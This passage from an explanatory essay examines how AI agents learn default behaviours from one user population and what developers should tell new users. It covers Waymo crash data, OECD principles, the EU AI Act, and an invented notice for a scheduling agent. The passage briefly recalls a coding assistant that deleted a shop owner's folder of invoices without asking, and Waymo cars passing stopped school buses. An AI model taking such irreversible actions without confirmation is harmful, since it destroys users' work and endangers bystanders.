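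In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did their own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure rested on two crashes in few miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

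Waymo's later figures for Austin, based on 15.8 million miles, show 79% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Although the two analyses count different kinds of crash, the early result was clearly too uncertain to judge Waymo's safety in Austin. Teoh and colleagues also relied on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and they could not analyse its competitors the same way because those companies publish little or none. They warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later.

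A developer gets evidence about a new city only after people there have used the service for some time. Atlanta first appeared in Waymo's analysis in June 2026, after about 5.4 million miles, when the reduction in injury crashes there was already statistically significant. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) also reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. However, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 30% chance of the same record. Waymo's next analysis, through June 2026, covered only five metropolitan areas, although Quartz listed 11 cities with an existing service.

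Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so all these comparisons could have looked excellent while cars were passing stopped buses. A developer entering a new place needs to ask people there which local rules matter, then count violations of those rules separately.

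## What do existing principles and laws require developers to disclose?

A developer can run all these tests without publishing the results. Under international principles, developers should be open about what causes a system's behaviour, but nobody can enforce those principles. A binding European law will require the providers of some systems to tell the organisations that use them how well the systems serve particular groups. However, a person whom an agent serves badly may learn only that it is an AI system.

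### The OECD principles

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which it revised in 2023 and 2024. It addresses governments and "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. AI actors include both the company that trains a coding assistant and a web-hosting firm that offers it to shop owners. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adopt it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

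Under the fairness principle, AI actors should respect equality, non-discrimination and diversity throughout the system's life. The principle includes no measure of fairness, so developers can't use it to determine how large a success gap is acceptable. It also calls for safeguards such as human oversight, including against unintentional misuse. A prompt before each deletion would be one such safeguard for the shop owner.

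The transparency principle has the most direct bearing on learned defaults. It asks AI actors to provide four kinds of information:

- what the system can and cannot do, in general terms
- the fact that people are dealing with an AI system
- "where feasible and useful", the data sources, factors, processes or logic that led to an output, in plain language
- whatever people harmed by an output need in order to challenge it.

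In the opening example, the third item could include that the assistant deleted the folder partly because experienced programmers rarely objected to such deletions. But if the habit is stored in the model's weights, the developer may be unable to trace the deletion to particular training sessions. The developer could still describe the source population in general terms, as one of the system's limitations.

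Under the OECD's robustness principle, a system should work appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. A company that sells its assistant to beginners can foresee that they will use it, so on a natural reading it could not excuse a failure by pointing out that the assistant had learned from experts. The OECD also wants people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly, but it does not specify who should have that power. Austin's school district did not have the power to stop Waymo's cars, though it could report them.

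Under a further principle, on accountability, AI actors should keep records of data sets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse outputs and answer questions. A developer that follows it would know which users its agent learned from, even if it never published that information.

### European rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and most of its detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, a category that depends largely on a system's intended use. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product-safety laws that cover goods such as medical devices. The coding assistant in the opening example would probably fall outside both annexes.

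Suppose instead that a company trains an agent to rank job applicants, using the choices of recruiters at technology firms, then sells it to hospitals hiring nurses. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so three articles would matter most.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires a provider's data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of that use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Whether the data are adequate therefore depends on the target population. A million choices by technology recruiters would not be enough for a system used by hospitals if hospitals look for different qualities.

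The company would also have to examine where its data came from, what it assumes the data represent, and any gaps that prevent it from complying. It would have to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

These duties depend on the purpose that the provider gives the system, so data for an agent intended to rank software engineers need only suit that purpose. Even representative data can produce a default that fails a minority, as in the earlier Borda count example. Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, so it is unclear whether it applies to lessons that an agent writes into a shared memory after release.

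Article 10 governs how the provider works, and the provider reports the results in the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, these instructions must cover:

- the system's purpose and the level of accuracy to expect
- foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy or create risks
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups and relevant information about the data sets
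- any changes to the system that the provider planned when it first assessed whether the system met the law's requirements
- the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance that the system needs.

The words "when appropriate" give the provider considerable discretion. The instructions for the recruitment agent might give only its average accuracy, even if it did badly with nurses who trained abroad. A provider that never measured the agent's accuracy for those nurses would have nothing to report, although its duty under Article 10 to look for bias would make not measuring it harder to defend.

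The requirement to list planned changes suits a system that changes rarely. A provider that retrained its agent every few hours, as Cursor did, could describe the procedure in advance, but not the behaviour the agent would learn.

The third article, *Article 15* in the European Commission's text, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

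If a high-risk system treated every default users kept as one they liked, as in the earlier example of long answers, the provider would have to address this feedback loop. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, but does not separately require it to describe the loop to anyone.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say have received little attention. Article 15 does not mention distribution shift, which makes it difficult to apply to learned defaults. A new group of users might count as a source of "inconsistencies" in the system's environment, but the article doesn't specify how large a shift the system must withstand. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods,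 which could eventually give providers a clearer target.

These three articles do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants performance figures for particular groups has to rely on other laws or negotiate for them in its contract.

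### What the user learns

The instructions under Article 13 are for deployers, and many people affected by a system are not deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities. The shop owner would count as a deployer when using an AI system to tidy the shop's website, but not when using it to sort family photographs. In the recruitment example, the hospital is the deployer, so it would receive the instructions, but the nurse applying for a job would not.

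One reason to inform deployers first is that they know more precisely how they will use a system and which people it is likely to affect, according to an explanatory passage of the law reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A hospital could compare the instructions with its own applicants and notice a poor match. But it has less reason than the nurse to worry about an error that harms only the nurse.

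The European Commission's text of *Article 50* requires providers to ensure that people know, by their first interaction with an AI system, that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers many systems that are not high-risk. The Commission names AI agents among the systems it covers, but agents that only work in the background or communicate with other machines are not covered. Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

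The Commission expects this notice to help people decide how much to trust what they receive, but it helps little with learned defaults. The shop owner already knew that the assistant was an AI system, but didn't know that it had learned from programmers who could usually recover a deleted folder.

People affected by high-risk systems have some further rights:

| Rule | Who provides the information | Who receives it | What they learn |
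|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Accuracy and limitations, with results for specific groups "when appropriate" |
| Article 26 | Employer | Workers and their representatives | That the workers will be subject to a high-risk system |
| Article 26 | Deployer of an Annex III system | People about whom it makes or assists decisions | That they are subject to a high-risk system |
| Article 50 | Provider | People who interact directly with an AI system | That it is an AI system |
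| Article 86 | Deployer | A person harmed by certain decisions, on request | The role of AI and the main elements of the decision |

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* includes the duty to workers, and the copy published by activeMind.legal includes the duty to other affected people. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

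An explanation under Article 86 might reveal a learned default. If the nurse asked why the agent had ranked the application low, the hospital might explain that the agent gave little weight to ward experience. The hospital could not add that the agent had learned this from technology recruiters unless the provider had told it. The nurse would also have to suspect a problem before asking, which is unlikely when all they see is an ordinary rejection letter.

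### Health software in the United States

A US rule for health software, known as HTI-1, came closer to requiring a description of the source population. The Department of Health and Human Services published the rule in January 2024, and it covers federally certified electronic health record systems. If the developer of such a system also supplies a predictive tool, the developer must give designated users access to 31 *source attributes*, which are plain-language descriptions of how it built and tested the tool.

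Several of these attributes concern how similar new patients are to those the model learned from. The developer has to describe which patients it included in the training data, how well they represent different demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the setting where clinicians will use the tool. The list also covers external validation, and the software must indicate if that information is unavailable. A hospital could use these details to judge whether a sepsis model had learned from patients like its own before testing the model.

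The rule requires only a description, so a developer could comply even by reporting that its data came from very different hospitals. The rule also doesn't give patients access to the attributes.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing the source attributes as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal alone does not change the requirement, so a hospital that relies on the attributes should check whether a final rule has removed them.

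The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, made similar recommendations in draft guidance in January 2025. It asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the data behind their models and report performance for subgroups of patients, but such guidance does not bind companies.

### Guidance and proposals for agents

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations tell users what an agent can do, which of their data it can access, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The shop owner would then have known that the assistant could delete folders, but not that it had learned to delete them without asking, or from whom.

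British regulators have so far relied on existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the United Kingdom's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) does not set policy, but all four regulators agree that agents remain subject to existing duties of transparency and fairness. An organisation also remains responsible for complying with the law when its agent acts autonomously.

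The paper comes close to describing learned defaults. The regulators warn that agents may behave in ways users don't expect, and that training data, persistent memory and outside tools can together produce biased or false outputs in different environments. They also note that people with weaker digital skills may struggle to correct an agent's errors, which would widen the correction gap.

The disclosures the regulators discuss mostly concern other matters, such as how an organisation uses personal data and whether undisclosed commercial partnerships influence an agent. Data protection law might require a company to tell earlier users that it keeps their sessions to improve its agent, but that would not tell new users where the agent's behaviour came from.

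Some existing duties cover the results customers get, and these may protect new users better than a disclosure notice. Under the United Kingdom's Consumer Duty, financial firms must deliver good outcomes for their customers, including when they use agents. A bank whose agent had learned from wealthy customers might have to find and correct poor advice to people on low incomes, whether or not it had disclosed whom the agent learned from. British consumer law also sets minimum standards for digital services and prohibits misleading claims. A company that advertised an untested assistant as suitable for beginners could be taking a legal risk.

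In the United States, no federal law comprehensively governs agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that most state AI laws cover narrow uses, such as deepfakes and political advertising. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. It would also prohibit agents from favouring the companies behind them at the user's expense.

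Genasci Smith and colleagues focus mainly on conflicts of interest, such as a shopping agent that recommends products because its owner earns a commission. They doubt that disclosure alone can solve this problem. Disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to assess the information, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. An agent's user may also never see the options that the agent rejected.

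Their objection also applies to learned defaults, but their remedy fits less well. They propose that developers and deployers should owe users a duty of loyalty, as some professionals owe their clients. This would require them to act in users' best interests and disclose any conflicts of interest. The assistant in the opening example had no such conflict. It deleted the invoices because it had learned the wrong idea of what the shop owner wanted. A duty of loyalty would help only if courts also took it to require companies to check whether their agents' learned defaults suited new users.

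### Dividing the duties between provider and deployer

Companies often build agents on another company's model, so it may be unclear which of them should look for a poor match. In a 2025 AI ethics conference paper, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose dividing duties between providers and deployers. They define a provider as any company that makes a general-purpose model available to others, whether or not it built the model, and a deployer as one that puts the model into a product or uses it internally.

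Raman and colleagues argue that a provider cannot make a model fair in advance for every use. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might fail to help researchers find old property deeds that barred people from buying homes because of their race. They therefore want providers to disclose which deployers use their models and in which fields, and to fund research into how training choices affect later products. If several products then failed the same group, investigators could check whether they shared a model.

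Deployers are closer to users, so they would have more to report:

- which social groups their users belong to
- how much of a user's history the system keeps, and how it uses that history to personalise answers
- what people use the system for, and whether the deployer has modified the model.

Deployers could give demographic data only to auditors and government agencies, because making it public could endanger some people, such as non-citizens and queer people. Raman and colleagues suggest telling the public what kind of personalisation a system uses and letting each user see the details of their own case.

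This would improve knowledge of the target population more than of the source population. Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to disclose their pretraining data or fine-tuning methods, which companies often treat as trade secrets and researchers can't yet interpret reliably. Leaving these out is reasonable for a data set containing much of the internet, but less convincing for information about the people whose choices trained the model, since Community Alignment reports its raters' countries and other characteristics. Without such details from the provider, a deployer could describe its own users accurately and still not know how far they differed from the people who shaped the model.

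The proposal also includes tests by deployers. Raman and colleagues recommend testing before and after release, using both real and artificial data, with some tests run by the company and others by outsiders. Outside auditors can search for harms that users don't notice or report, although companies rarely give auditors the same access as their own staff.

Disclosure requirements also have drawbacks. Raman and colleagues warn that heavy reporting duties could burden small companies and strengthen large ones, and that a government with few legal limits could use data about users for surveillance. They suggest deciding which systems to cover based on how severe and widespread the harm could be, who would suffer it, and whether people can choose to avoid the system. Under these criteria, a simple program that allocates organs for transplant would face closer scrutiny than a much larger model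 that suggests recipes.

### What developers publish

Many developers now publish *model cards*, short documents that describe a model and its tests. Some have also released studies of how their systems treat different people. Raman and colleagues cite an audit in which OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses to users from different backgrounds. Only OpenAI could have done this audit, because it required access to private conversations. Outsiders depend on OpenAI to repeat it to learn whether the gaps between groups have changed.

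Such openness appears to be unusual. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The developers that did publish results may not have broken them down by user group, since safety tests don't always compare groups.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people use their models after release. Outsiders would need this information to compare the source population with the target population.

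## What should new users be told, and will they use it?

New users need to know only enough about an agent's training data to decide whether to use the agent, which settings to change and what to check, although an outside researcher may want to know everything. A developer can judge each item in a notice to new users by whether it helps with one of these decisions.

### Transparency: where the defaults came from and how to change them

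A notice should state whose behaviour the defaults came from and when the developer recorded it. If the coding assistant in the opening example had come with the sentence "It learned from programmers who usually kept backups", the shop owner could have copied the website before letting it start. That sentence is useful because it names the trait that made deleting folders fairly safe. "It learned from two million sessions in 40 countries" would not have helped, even if true. The date matters because habits change. A scheduling agent that learned before a firm moved to a four-day week would keep booking meetings on Fridays.

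Developers may object that such a description could expose people in small groups, since "the night nurses at one clinic" might mean five people. A developer can describe small groups more broadly in public and give the finer breakdown only to auditors. A rival learns little from "office staff with regular hours", and users don't need to know the training method, so developers have a weak case for calling the information a trade secret. Their case is stronger when one large customer supplied most of the data, because even a broad description could reveal a confidential contract.

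Users also need a list of the behaviours the defaults govern, so that they can decide what to check. An entry such as "it moves meetings without asking" gives them a specific action to check, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not. The list needs a date and regular updates because it will never be complete. Developers discover some defaults only after release, as Cursor did with Composer's habit of asking questions.

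The notice should then explain how to change, reset or refuse the defaults. "Reset" is ambiguous because it may delete only what the agent has learned from the current user, which would bring back the defaults learned from other people. Users who want to avoid those defaults too need a separate option. If a habit is in the model's weights, the developer may be able to override it but not remove it, and should tell users so.

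A box for written instructions is a poor substitute for specific settings. When Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions telling a chatbot when to personalise its answers, many of the instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". People who wrote clearer instructions disagreed with each other. About 22% of people did not want personalised answers about work, while 9% wanted them only for work.

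Users should also be able to see and correct what the agent has inferred about them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people using Microsoft's Copilot, one participant realised only when asked about privacy that a request for halal restaurants could reveal their religion. The paper recommends showing people such inferences so that they can correct or delete them. For learned defaults, the most useful inference to show is which group the agent has put the user in. A night nurse classed as an office worker could then correct the mistake in one step, instead of undoing its effects one by one.

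### Robustness: whether the defaults suit the user's situation

The developer should tell new users about any known differences between them and the source population, because users can't always work these out from a description of the source. A nurse may read that an agent learned from office staff and not realise that it will treat the morning after a night shift as free time. A developer that has compared the two populations can point this out.

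Users also need to know how quickly the agent adapts, and from what signals, so they can decide whether to tolerate a few errors or change a setting now. Lebedeva and colleagues' university quiz shows how specific a developer can be. Their system processed each day's answers together after the day ended, so a student's answers could not change that day's questions. They could have told students, "Today's questions are based on last year's students. Your answers will start to affect your questions tomorrow."

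The signals an agent learns from matter because users may correct it in ways that it does not record. If a scheduling agent learns only when someone presses "Undo", a person who moves the meeting back in another calendar program teaches it nothing. For habits in a model's weights, the developer can report how many corrections people needed in a test before the behaviour stopped, because it can't calculate the speed of adaptation from a formula.

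Finally, users need to know whom to tell when something goes wrong, and what that person can do. Correcting the agent may change its behaviour only for that user, but a report can lead the developer to change the default for everyone. The contact should therefore be someone who can repair the damage and report the problem to the people who maintain the agent.

### Fairness: results for similar users and effects on others

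An average success rate doesn't help a member of a group the agent serves badly. The notice should give results for groups that readers can recognise as their own, and name the groups the developer has not tested. Otherwise, readers may assume the average applies to them.

Even an accurate figure can give people false reassurance if it comes from the wrong test. Erlei, Cau and colleagues studied this with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether to approve a loan. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

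Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the poor ones. The researchers used these to represent systems that do well in tests but fail elsewhere, for example because their training data was biased. A learned default that scored well only with its source population has the same weakness. The value of a high-accuracy label depended on how many poor systems were in the pool:

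| Poor systems in the pool | Chance that a system with a high-accuracy label is good | Average success of such systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | 34% |

The labels helped people avoid poor systems enough to offset a doubling in how many there were. But this benefit shrank when nine in ten systems were poor. In that pool, even systems labelled high-accuracy were right only 34% of the time on average. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so trusting the label was worse than ignoring the AI systems.

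Another 30 people chose from the pool with nine poor systems, but saw a second label showing whether each system's data was good enough for it to work elsewhere. They avoided the poor systems. The remaining system was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

The objection about false reassurance is therefore partly right. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing results for each group alongside the average. Controls and safer defaults can limit the damage from a wrong figure, but they can't correct the figure. As Erlei and colleagues point out, companies have an incentive to reveal favourable results and hide the others, so users still depend on outsiders to check a voluntary notice.

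Developers should give exact numbers where they have them. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei and Bizer (2026) offered 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products and one personalised by AI. To get the personalised basket, people had to share data that could leak to pricing algorithms. Stating a leak risk of 30% did not change how many people chose personalisation, but stating a range of 10% to 50%, which has the same midpoint, reduced that number.

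This creates a problem for honest developers, because results from a small group have a wide range of plausible values. Hiding the range would mislead users, so developers should explain that it is wide because few people took part. Participants also tended to bid more for privacy labels than the labels were worth, which is another sign that a notice can reassure people more than it should.

Fairness also requires telling users whether their behaviour will shape the agent for later users, so that they can decide whether to contribute. People may object even if they keep using the product. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans to train AI on users' personal data, but only 7% wanted the company to use theirs. noyb opposes the practice, so it had an interest in the result.

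How people react to being told that their data will train a model seems to depend on context. In a 2026 scenario study by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 157 people each judged 12 descriptions of research projects that used language models. Being told that their data would train a model did not make them less willing to take part. People may trust researchers more than a social media company, or find it easier to agree to an imaginary request than a real one.

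The developer should ask for this contribution separately and without a reward. Wang and colleagues found that people were twice as likely to hand over their chatbot's stored memories when offered an extra $0.40. A small discount could therefore lead many users to consent whether or not they want to contribute.

### Three layers

These items are too much to read before using a new product, and too little for an auditor. A developer can divide them into a sentence at first use, a one-page notice, and a technical record for deployers and auditors:

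| Item | Sentence at first use | One-page notice | Technical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the defaults | Kind of user | Numbers, places and dates | Full breakdown of recorded traits |
| Behaviours they govern | The riskiest one | Every known one that users would notice | Where the agent stores each one |
| Known differences | The most important one | Others, with an example | Comparison of the two populations |
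| Results by group | A warning if a group does worse | Rates, ranges and untested groups | Test design, raw counts and comparison with a cold start |
| Speed of adaptation | | Number of corrections needed | Prior strength, signals and update times |
| Controls | A button | Every setting and what it resets | Settings that a deployer can lock |
| Effect on other users | | Whether it happens and how to stop it | Which data the developer keeps, and for how long |
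| Contact | | Where to report and what happens next | Past incidents and corrections |

The first layer leaves out how the agent treats its users' data because the developer should ask them separately before using that data for other people. The technical record would include more than the performance figures that European law will require for high-risk systems.

A small study of news readers supports this division. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice reduced their trust. Both notices made people check sources more often, and the detailed one had a larger effect. About two-thirds preferred the detailed notice, and most of the others wanted the option to open the details if they needed them.

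For learned defaults, lower trust can be the right result. A shift worker, for example, should trust an agent less if it learned only from office staff. The loss of trust is therefore not necessarily a reason for developers to keep notices short. Ideally, people who resemble the source population would keep their trust and others would check the agent more. The study did not test this, because its notices described how journalists had used AI, not whether the articles suited a particular reader.

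### A specimen notice

The scheduling agent Slotter, both notices and all their numbers are invented. Slotter books and moves meetings. It learned from office staff, and the company now offers it to hospitals and shops. At first use, each person reads one sentence:

> Slotter learned when to move meetings from office staff with regular hours, and it makes more mistakes for people who work shifts.

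Two buttons follow, "Ask me first" and "Let it decide", with neither selected in advance. If the user closes the message without choosing, Slotter asks first. A link leads to the one-page notice:

> **Slotter's starting habits (invented example)**
>
> Updated 2 November 2026
>
> *Where they came from.* Slotter learned from 18,000 office staff at 40 companies in Britain and Ireland between January and June 2026. About 96% of them worked regular daytime hours.
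>
> *What they affect.* These habits determine when Slotter moves a meeting without asking, how long it makes meetings and which hours it treats as free. Slotter always asks before it cancels anything or moves an appointment with someone outside your organisation.
>
> *How you may differ.* We now offer Slotter to hospital and shop staff. Of the 600 we surveyed, 58% work shifts. After a night shift, Slotter may book a meeting while you are asleep.
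>
> *How well it works.* In September, we let Slotter move meetings without asking, then asked people whether each move suited them. Office staff (400 people) said yes to 91% of moves, staff on day and evening shifts (300 people) to 74%, and night staff to 61%. We tested only 22 night staff, so the true figure for them could be anywhere from about 47% to 75%. We have not tested Slotter with people who use a screen reader or work for two employers.
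>
> *How it adapts.* If you choose "Let it decide", Slotter learns overnight from the moves you keep or undo in the app. It starts asking after nine moves if you undo them all, but may never start if you undo only half. It doesn't learn from changes you make in another calendar.
>
> *How to change it.* "Ask me first" takes effect at once and adds about four questions a week. "Forget me" deletes what Slotter has learned from you and brings back the office habits. "Start plain" removes the office habits too, so Slotter will also ask about meeting lengths and free hours until it has learned yours.
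>
> *Your effect on others.* We don't use your choices to set other people's starting habits unless you turn on "Share". You can turn it off later, but we can't remove your influence from versions we have already released.
>
> *If something goes wrong.* You can press "Report" beside the meeting. A person will reply within two working days and can restore your calendar to any day in the past 30.

The figure of nine comes from the formula for prior strength. Slotter starts with the office staff's 91% as its estimate and gives it the weight of ten observations. It starts asking when the estimate falls below 50%. If a new user undoes the first nine moves, the estimate drops to 9.1 / 19, or 48%. If they undo only half the moves, it gets closer to 50% but, on average, never falls below it. Few users would guess that undoing half the moves isn't enough, and some would wait weeks for an improvement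 that wouldn't come.

The range for night staff assumes that each person judged four moves and that answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. A night nurse can't tell from this range exactly how well Slotter will work, but has good reason to choose "Ask me first".

Compare this with a notice of a more familiar kind, also invented:

> Slotter uses advanced AI trained on diverse, high-quality data to give every user a smarter calendar. It learns your preferences over time. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

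The nurse can't use any of this to choose a setting, although a company could defend every sentence. The nurse can't tell from "diverse" whether the data included shift workers, and "over time" could mean a week or never. The nurse is also asked to check important information but has to guess which information that is.

Real companies give similar answers even to customers who ask directly. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what companies tell public bodies about the AI systems they sell, and includes example answers about training data, scored from 1 to 3. A company selling software that detects objects in city images scored 1. It called its data proprietary and "exceeding industry best-practice standards", but did not say what the data contained.

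A company selling an AI writing tool scored 3. It said it trained the tool on a random sample of text from individual free accounts, not business ones, after removing identifying details. A public body could infer that the tool had learned from people using it privately and might not suit official letters. But this answer doesn't show how well the tool works for office staff, so even a good description of the source population needs to be accompanied by test results.

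### Do people read notices?

People rarely ask for this information. None of the participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data. A developer therefore can't rely on users to ask the agent about its defaults.

Offering the information isn't enough either. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Participants decided whether to accept offers, and the researchers told only some of them that their decisions would train an AI system.

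In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether people could opt into the training and whether they could read an explanation of how their data would train AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most chose not to read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often, which cost them money.

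The second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations. People spent a similar amount of time on each, and their behaviour changed to a similar extent. Shortening a notice may therefore do little to increase reading, and people probably skim long ones.

These results support putting the most important fact beside the choice, as in Slotter's first sentence. They also show that clicking "I agree" is poor evidence that someone knows what they agreed to. But the experiments were about using people's data to train AI, and participants gained no practical benefit from reading about that. People might read more when a notice could save them from missing a meeting. No experiment has yet tested a notice about where an agent's defaults came from.

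The participants also chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Earlier work makes it more likely that knowing about the training had some effect of its own. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system habits they wanted it to have. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who thought they were training AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, and the change persisted afterwards.

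### How a notice changes the next default

If informed users behave differently, a notice also affects the data the developer uses to learn the next default. Suppose people who have read Slotter's notice undo 60% of the moves they dislike, partly to teach the agent, and others undo 40%. If 10% of users read the notice, users undo 42% of unwelcome moves overall. If a better design raises the share of readers to 40%, the figure rises to 48%. The developer could conclude that the agent had got worse, although its behaviour had not changed.

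This effect could be useful, because defaults tend to look more popular in logs than they are, and readers who undo more moves partly correct that error. But they could also overcorrect by undoing moves they would otherwise have accepted. Readers may also differ from other users. If mostly experienced users read the notice and turn on "Share", the next default will suit experienced users.

Treiman and colleagues recommend that developers document such changes in behaviour and account for them. Slotter's developer could record whether each person who shares data has opened the notice, then compare the choices of those who have and those who haven't before combining them. The developer should also disclose that it records this.

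### Who carries the burden?

A notice can shift responsibility from the company to its users. If a night nurse misses a meeting, the company can point to the page that explained the risk. The nurse may have had no time to read it, or may have read it and not known what to do.

Some people can also act on information more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) analyses this mathematically for scoring systems such as credit scores. In its model, people receive imprecise information about how they are scored, then change their behaviour to get a better result, which is easier for one group than for the other.

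The simplest case has one behaviour to change and people who take the information at face value. Their average net benefit is then (θ² − σ²) / 2a, where θ is how much the behaviour really matters, σ is the typical error in the information and a is the cost of changing. With θ = 1, and changing twice as costly for one group (a = 2) as for the other (a = 1), the benefits are:

| Typical error (σ) | Group that changes easily | Group that finds it hard | Gap |
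|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

Accurate information helps both groups, but it helps the group that can change easily twice as much. The gap narrows as the information becomes less accurate, and it disappears at σ = 1, where neither group benefits. If the information is even worse, the group that can change easily loses more, because it puts more effort into the wrong changes. When people also weigh the information against what they already believe, the gap stays within limits and is often smallest at an intermediate level of accuracy.

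This is a poor argument for vague notices, because in this example they make the groups equal by taking a benefit away from everyone. Making it easier for people to change works better. If changing were as easy for the second group as for the first, both would gain 0.50 from accurate information. The model covers people who adapt to a scoring system, so it applies only loosely to an agent's users, who can often change the agent instead. This helps because a developer can add one button that makes a setting easy for everyone to change.

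Safer defaults protect people who never read the notice. Suppose 1,000 hospital staff on day and evening shifts start using Slotter, which would move four meetings a week for each of them. If it moved meetings without asking, 26% of the 4,000 moves would not suit the user, or 1,040 a week. If one person in five read the notice and switched to "Ask me first", about 832 unsuitable moves would remain. If Slotter asked everyone first by default, it would avoid nearly all of them even if nobody read the notice. But users would get 4,000 questions a week, most of them about moves that would have suited them.

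Asking first therefore answers much of the objection that people don't read notices, and part of the objection about burden. But people who face many questions may start saying yes without thinking, and the developer can't ask about every small choice an agent makes. The notice is still useful for users who want fewer questions and for problems the developer didn't foresee.

Controls also help only people who are free to use them. If a hospital requires its staff to use Slotter and locks the setting to "Let it decide", the nurse can't change it, even after reading an excellent notice. The technical record should therefore show deployers which groups would do worse under each setting, and the company could stop deployers from locking the settings that protect those groups.

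Other people affected by an agent may never see a notice. When Slotter moves a meeting between a nurse and a colleague, the nurse may be the only one using Slotter, and the colleague may have to rearrange childcare. The shop owner's customers were in a similar position if they needed copies of last year's invoices, and so were the children whose school buses Waymo's cars passed. A notice to the user can't give these people a choice, so the developer has to protect them through the default.
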